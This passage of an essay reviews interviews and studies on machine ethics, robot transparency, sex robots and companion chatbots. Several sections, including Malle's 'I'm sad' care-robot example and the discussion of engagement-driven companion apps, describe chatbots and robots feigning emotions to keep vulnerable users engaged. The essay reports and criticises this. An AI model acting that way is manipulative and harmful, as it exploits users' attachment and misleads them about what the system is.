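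IEEE (2022) approved the standard in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and still lists it as active. The working group has no current projects, and IEEE retires standards that go ten years without revision. Like most technical standards, this one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A newer, related standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), classifies the information that people may need about an AI system. European standards bodies have adopted it.

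### Semler's case for leaving moral decisions to people

Winfield's robot does the right thing, in a very limited environment, because its designers built it to. Jen Semler's standard for moral agency is more demanding. In her conversation with Byford, recorded in November 2025, she defined a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action. It must act rather than merely behave, which she thinks requires mental states such as beliefs and desires.

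Semler does not think a moral agent must be conscious. She asked Byford to imagine a philosophical zombie, a being exactly like a person except that it experiences nothing. It could still pick out what matters morally in a situation, weigh the considerations and decide, so she counts it as a moral agent. Building an artificial moral agent would require giving a machine all those capacities, and Semler said no existing system is even close. She thinks it is possible in principle, but raising a child is the only sure way she knows to produce a moral agent.

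Byford and Semler then discussed a dilemma from a paper Semler was writing. People want AI systems that work without supervision, because a system whose every step needs checking saves little effort. But most decisions involve values, and nobody can neatly separate the moral part and leave it to humans. A system that works alone in many settings therefore needs to be very good at morality, and present systems aren't. Developers can release them anyway and accept the harm, or restrict them and make them less useful.

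Winfield's robot seems to avoid the dilemma. Nobody approves its moves, it has none of the capacities Semler listed, and it never failed when it had one stand-in to protect. It could do this because people had decided in advance that a fall is worse than a collision and that the person's safety comes before the robot's. Nothing else in the arena mattered morally until the experimenters added a second stand-in, and then the robot often saved neither. So Semler is right about machines meant to work anywhere, but a restricted machine may be more useful than her dilemma suggests. A robot that only stops people falling into holes is worth having on a building site, and it is the kind of narrow tool Semler hopes for.

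Winfield doesn't claim much more for it than that. He told Elektor, in *Professor Alan Winfield*, that his robots "can not choose", but added that being programmed to behave ethically does not make something unethical. In his slides for PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy of AI, he uses a scale from the philosopher James Moor. It runs from machines whose effects people can judge ethically, through those designed to avoid bad effects and those that can reason about ethics, to full ethical agents, which make moral judgements and justify them. The hole robot probably belongs in the middle. Semler's definition is close to the top, so she and Winfield could agree about everything the robot does and disagree only about whether to call it ethical.

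Her other argument applies however competent machines are. She said a judge deciding on bail should care about more than the chance of reoffending, even if engineers had removed all bias from the prediction. The defendant is owed a decision by someone who recognises him as a person and takes responsibility. Semler said she might be bad at moral decisions, but she is accountable for them, can give her reasons and "can genuinely apologise". The argument is strong for bail but weak for the hole, because somebody about to fall in doesn't care whether her rescuer could apologise afterwards.

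It is also hard to reconcile with the zombie. If a being that feels nothing can be a moral agent, it can presumably apologise too, yet many people would think an apology without regret is worthless. Byford touched on this when he asked how anyone would punish a machine, and Semler replied that it depends on one's theory of responsibility. On Bryson's theory, in which penalties work because people dread isolation and loss, the zombie could not be held responsible.

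Semler also said that humans are currently much better than AI systems at making moral decisions. She cited no test, and AI systems have improved considerably since then.

### Rules, examples and language models

Discussing progress in machine ethics with Byford in June 2024, Wallach said that computer scientists talk a lot about "value alignment" but that "there's been very little work that has been done". He mentioned a few new experiments that combine top-down design, in which engineers write moral rules, with bottom-up design, in which a system learns from examples. Winfield's robot is almost entirely top-down, while the Andersons' is closer to a mixture because people chose the duties and software learned how to rank them.

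Wallach and his co-author Colin Allen had discussed Delphi, a purely bottom-up system from the Allen Institute for AI, in another interview for the Carnegie Council. Delphi was a language model trained on people's moral judgements that gave verdicts on situations users typed in. Allen said that it condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children but accepted genocide if it saved enough people. He thought the developers should have foreseen this, and that a system needs the capacity to reflect on principles as well as learned responses. Delphi was an early model, and later ones would not necessarily repeat its mistakes. The mistakes still illustrate how a system that learns only from examples may pick up the words that usually go with a verdict and miss the reason for it.

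Wallach told Byford he was less afraid of superintelligence than of people overestimating how intelligent systems are and letting them make critical decisions. Semler had a similar worry about language models. She said that companies can add guardrails and further training, but that a model that can't truly reason about morality will never be fully safe. People aren't fully safe either, even though they can reason about morality, so for any particular use it makes more sense to compare the model's record with that of whoever would otherwise do the job.

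Rebecca Raper doubts that anyone should put human values into a model, because somebody has to choose whose values they are. She also thinks guardrails are like policing, because more powerful systems need more of it and it will never catch everything. In Byford and Raper, recorded in May 2026, she argued for human involvement from the first stage of training, with a governance framework that shapes how the system makes decisions and a check before release.

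Byford asked how that would work for a general system that people can ask about anything. Raper said the area needed work and gave the example of age ratings for films. It's an odd example for her purpose, because censors rate a film after it is made, and a rating restricts who can see the film without changing its content. Her proposal also still requires someone to choose values, such as what suits a ten-year-old, and Byford pointed out that developers already make choices like this when they select training data. She is more persuasive about checks before release, which hospitals and factories already expect of other machines.

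She also said that engineers now put language models into robots, so that a person can tell a mechanical arm to fetch the blue cube and the model works out what to do. In her experience, many of these engineers install packaged AI systems without knowing the risks. She said industrial robotics has a long safety tradition, but it developed around machines that did not make decisions this way.

That change makes Winfield's kind of accountability harder. In his robot, the reason for a rescue is a row of numbers that an investigator can read and recalculate. His 2022 specification has fields for text commands and replies, so a recorder could store the request for the cube and the model's reply. But as Byford told Semler, it is hard to tell afterwards whether a neural network weighed up a decision or repeated a pattern in its data, and a written explanation from the model would not settle that.

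## Kate Devlin, Bertram Malle and others on treating machines as people

Byford met Devlin in Bristol for their July 2019 episode. The episode summary lists their topics, from chatbots and intimacy to deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), but does not include her arguments. She had published *Turned On*, a book about sex robots, the year before, and explained her thinking in other interviews around that time.

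### Devlin's doubts about humanlike sex robots

In *Sex and Robots*, Hogan (2019) interviewed Devlin for the Irish magazine Hot Press less than a month before the episode came out. She told him that engineers are "rubbish" at making humanlike robots and that she did not expect them to improve. She knew of only one serious manufacturer, Abyss Creations, with fifteen people on its factory floor. Its product, Harmony, was a sex doll with a motorised head that could smile and turn, but nothing below the neck moved. The pornography industry was doing well without robots and had no interest in paying for better ones.

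During a Covid lockdown, the presenters of New Humanist's podcast asked her whether sex robots could end human relationships. She said humans have a genetic drive to meet other humans and pass on their genes. That argument is weak, especially given her earlier statement to Hogan that only about 0.1% of sex acts lead to pregnancy. Her better argument was that people are good at sorting others into social categories, and are giving machines a new category instead of using them as substitute humans. She said users know all along that they are dealing with technology, so "there's no deception going on".

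Her evidence came mostly from men who own sex dolls. Many told her that companionship mattered more to them than sex. They gave the dolls names and life stories, and some made friends with other owners through online forums. She saw no sign that they were violent towards women, and told Hogan that calls to ban sex robots were "knee jerk moral policing", though she did want the law to restrict robots that resemble children. Her interviews show that some people live happily with dolls. They don't establish how common that is, because owners who agree to talk to a researcher may well be more contented and considerate than those who don't.

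Devlin did object to the robots' design. She told New Humanist that men were building them for other men, because the companies had grown out of the sex doll market and nobody had properly studied who else might want one. The result, she said, was a reductive stereotype of a woman. She would rather have a "sex duvet" that hugs, vibrates and soothes. At two events she ran in 2016 and 2017, teams built soft tentacles that curl around the body when someone squeezes a controller, inflatable tubes that give a hug, and a shawl with sensors that lets the wearer feel virtual rose petals landing. She said such projects struggle to get funding because many investors avoid anything sexual.

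A duvet can comfort someone without imitating a person, but the market went towards software that talks like a person and has no body. Devlin partly foresaw this. She told Hogan that Abyss would do much better with its $20 virtual girlfriend app than with the robot, and that she expected more attachment to machines, "not necessarily sex". Deepfakes were the part of AI that frightened her. People were already using them to put an actress's face into pornography.

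### Loving a chatbot while knowing what it is

By July 2026, when Devlin was a professor at King's College London, chatbots could hold a long conversation. In Byline Times' *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel* (2026), she said chatbots have no consciousness or feelings and only predict words that sound human. People respond to them anyway, as they do to characters in novels or celebrities who don't know them. She saw nothing wrong with someone finding real happiness this way, unless it was harming their daily life.

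Researchers have long known that people suspend disbelief and react socially to computers, but Devlin also described something she had never come across before. Users were telling her, "I know it's not real, but my one is real." They may only mean that their feelings are real, which Devlin accepts. But if they mean that their own chatbot is an exception, her earlier claim that nobody is under an illusion doesn't hold for them. She also pointed out that the comparison with novels is limited because a chatbot talks back. It can also ask its user to stay if a company decides that it should.

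Devlin called the cases in which chatbot use has ended in death "edge cases". She said that nobody should dismiss them but that millions of people use companion apps without such problems. She cited a British government institute's finding that 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for emotional purposes every day. She admitted that companies keep their data from researchers, who have to rely on discussion forums and users' own reports. That makes it hard to know how many companion app users are doing well.

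Devlin wants regulation that holds companies to account, according to Plutopia News Network's *Kate Devlin* (2026), a summary of another interview. She gave more detail to Byline Times, but mainly about social media. She wanted platforms to stop endless scrolling and automatic video, and she complained that regulators are slow and that their fines are tiny compared with the companies' income. On AI, she wanted people to be able to refuse features that companies now switch on by default. She did not propose a comparable rule for companion apps, but one might forbid chatbots to plead with users who want to log off. She rejects the defence that companies merely build a tool and other people use it. That theme also gives openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology* (2026), a podcast interview from November, its title.

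### Malle's four kinds of trust

Malle was more suspicious of machines that act as if they had feelings. He told Byford in 2019 that researchers understood trust between people fairly well but did not know how far the idea carries over to machines. Byford and Malle discussed four things that people may trust a machine to have:

- *Reliability:* it does the same job again and again with little variation, like a factory robot.
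- *Capability:* it can probably manage something slightly new, or the same task in a slightly different place.
- *Sincerity:* what it says and does matches what is going on inside it.
- *Ethical integrity:* it keeps to the norms of its role, treats people fairly and has their interests in mind.

Malle called sincerity and ethical integrity moral forms of trust, which until recently had existed almost entirely between humans. As an example of how a machine could fail, he described a robot that says "I'm sad" when it has no state like sadness, which he called deceptive. People would have to decide whether to believe the robot or recognise that its program was manipulating them.

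Suppose a care robot says "I'm sad" whenever an old man gets up to leave the room. It is reliable if it does so every time, and capable if it can still tell when he is leaving a room after he moves to a different house. It is still insincere, because nothing in it corresponds to sadness. If the manufacturer added the line to keep him talking, the robot also lacks ethical integrity, because it serves the company's interests at his expense. "My battery is low" could be sincere, because the robot has a battery and he could check the gauge.

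What counts as a matching state is harder to settle, and Malle did not specify how close the resemblance has to be. An engineer could give the robot a number labelled "sadness" that rises when it is alone and makes it move more slowly. The sentence would then correspond to something, though few people would say the robot was sad. Malle complained about a company that advertised an "emotion engine" in its robots, so he would presumably want more than a label.

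Malle and Devlin also seem to mean different things by deception. For Devlin it depends on what the user believes, so an owner who knows that a doll feels nothing is not deceived. For Malle, a robot deceives if its words don't match its workings. Devlin's account better explains why novels and dolls are mostly harmless. But the old man may know that the robot feels nothing and still sit down again, because it is hard to walk out on someone who sounds upset. Malle's test would count this as deception. The British principles of robotics might also rule it out, since they forbid using an illusion of emotion to exploit vulnerable users.

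Malle wanted people to have "well calibrated trust" in machines rather than as much trust as possible. They would rely on a machine only for what they had evidence it could do. At the time he thought that people either trusted machines too little or were too easily impressed, for instance by assuming that Alexa understands a conversation because it speaks so well. He wanted machines to give the actual reasons for their actions, and worried that a neural network would leave users with either no explanation they could follow or a fake one. Today's chatbots make this calibration harder because they are neural networks and speak far better than Alexa did in 2019.

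### Showing people how a robot decides

Rob Wortham tested one way of giving people better evidence. He and Byford discussed robot transparency and people's mental models of robots in April 2017, but *Robot transparency with Rob Wortham* (Byford and Wortham, 2017) includes only a short written summary of the conversation. A paper he presented that August with Bryson and Andreas Theodorou, another computer scientist at Bath, describes the experiment.

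Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, used a small, cheap robot on tracks that roams looking for humans. Its program has six "drives", including exploring, avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and sleeping to save the battery. A screen showed these drives as a labelled diagram and highlighted whichever was active. Half the participants saw the robot with this display and half without it. They described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. One researcher, who did not know each person's group, scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 6.

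In one version, 45 people watched a five-minute video online. In the other, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes.

| Result | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
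| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display nearly doubled accuracy in both versions, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred trials. This is good evidence that the display helped, although some of the improvement may have come from simply reading labels such as "Detect Human", which revealed much of the answer. Even so, the average score with the display was under 4 out of 6, and some participants with science or engineering degrees still made up elaborate purposes for the robot. One thought it was mapping the room in three dimensions and might be about to throw something into a bucket.

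Later work found similar benefits. Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports that the display also helped a larger, international sample. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot announce its decisions aloud and found an improvement similar to the one from the screen.

People who saw the display in the video version were more likely to say that the robot was thinking, although Wortham and colleagues had expected people who understood the robot better to describe it in less human terms. The difference was barely statistically significant in the video version and not significant in the science centre. The researchers suggested that viewers had assumed moving around a room was easy and were surprised by how many steps it took. Calling those steps "thinking" is not obviously a mistake, and the display made no significant difference to how intelligent people thought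 the robot was.

The experiment therefore supports Malle's hope that people can learn what a machine does if someone shows them, though nobody can yet show a chatbot's reasons on a screen as six labelled boxes. Bryson has long wanted people to stop treating machines as persons, but the experiment gives less support to the idea that transparency will achieve this. It also did not measure trust or attachment, and people have little reason to become attached to a tracked robot that never speaks.

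### Managing anthropomorphism, and who profits from it

Gunkel thinks trying to stop people anthropomorphising would be a mistake. In Byford and Gunkel, he said that anthropomorphism is how social creatures make sense of others, "a feature to be managed, not a bug to be eliminated". He recalled that after vandals wrecked hitchBOT, the hitchhiking robot, people wrote on social media as if a friend had died. People were similarly upset when the robotics company Boston Dynamics filmed staff kicking its robots and hitting them with a hockey stick to show how stable they were.

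Malle would probably agree that nobody can eliminate the tendency to treat machines as people. He told Byford that people's responses to machines that act like agents have evolved, biologically and culturally, and that he was not sure people would ever unlearn them. HitchBOT is an easy case of this tendency because the people who mourned it lost nothing by doing so, and it was not designed to keep them talking. Gunkel said people were only beginning to understand how to manage the tendency, but he did not say who should manage it.

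Semler gave Byford a reason not to leave this to the companies that design the machines. She said that they have an incentive to make products that people are likely to anthropomorphise, which she thought dangerous because it is so hard to test whether a machine is conscious. In Byford and Semler, she gave two explanations for why companies chose a conversational style. The pessimistic one is that it manipulates users into coming back. The other is that a system is much more useful if people can talk to it in ordinary language.

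Both explanations are probably true, to degrees that vary by product. There is direct evidence of the pessimistic one for companion apps. The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025), an opinion column, quotes Artem Rodichev, the founder of Ex-Human, who said that conversational AI should "prioritise emotional engagement". He was pleased that users spent hours with his chatbots, longer than on Instagram or TikTok. According to the column, sessions on companion apps tend to last four times as long as the average on ChatGPT. The usefulness of plain language is enough to explain the style of a general assistant, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot would claim to miss its user.

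Byford suggested making chatbots sound bizarre and robotic, and Semler agreed, although her own point about usefulness counts against it. A milder remedy is to tell users they are talking to a machine, as SB 243, a Californian law on companion chatbots, requires. Bennett School (2025) doubts this will do much, because people can know they are talking to code and have the same experience anyway. It quotes a Reddit user with an AI companion who does not doubt "the reality of my relationship with her". Devlin has heard much the same from users.

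### What has happened to people with AI companions

Devlin correctly predicted in 2019 that people would take to conversation with machines sooner than to robot bodies. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. It is much less clear whether this does them good.

According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a study by Yutong Zhang of Stanford and her colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found that the users who confided most freely in AI companions had the lowest well-being in the study. The pattern was strongest among those with the fewest people to talk to. Confiding usually brings people closer, partly because the listener confides something in return, but a chatbot has nothing of its own to confide. Zhang compared AI companionship to a snack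 or junk food, which is appealing for a while but lacks what people need for long-term emotional health.

This casts some doubt on Devlin's view that serious harm is confined to a small number of cases. If well-being is lower among people who confide heavily in chatbots, those at risk may include many who would never appear in a news report. But the difference does not show that chatbots lower well-being. Unhappy people with nobody else to talk to have the most reason to confide in a machine, and some of them might feel worse without it. To test whether companion chatbots cause the harm, researchers would have to follow people from before they started using one, or assign use at random.

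The finding fits Malle's worry about sincerity rather well. A companion that replies "I've felt that way too" imitates the exchange that makes confiding in a friend worthwhile, but it has no such feelings to share. The result does not prove that insincerity causes the harm. To test that, Zhang's comparison would have to include a chatbot that was just as attentive but never claimed to have feelings. That experiment would also test Semler's suspicion, since a company that wanted only to be useful should be content to sell the chatbot that claims no feelings.

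Other research gives some support to Devlin's calmer view. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers described a wide range of involvement and accepted that the bonds can mean a great deal to people, but found that the studies established neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. However, 12 studies are not many, and the lack of proof does not rule out addiction.

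In June 2026, without waiting for better evidence, the British government announced a plan to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) argues that the government has misjudged the danger, because teenagers who use a chatbot as a companion overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT, and they treat it as a confidant more than a partner. If confiding is the risky part, as Zhang's results suggest it might be, a ban on romantic chatbots would not prevent most of it.
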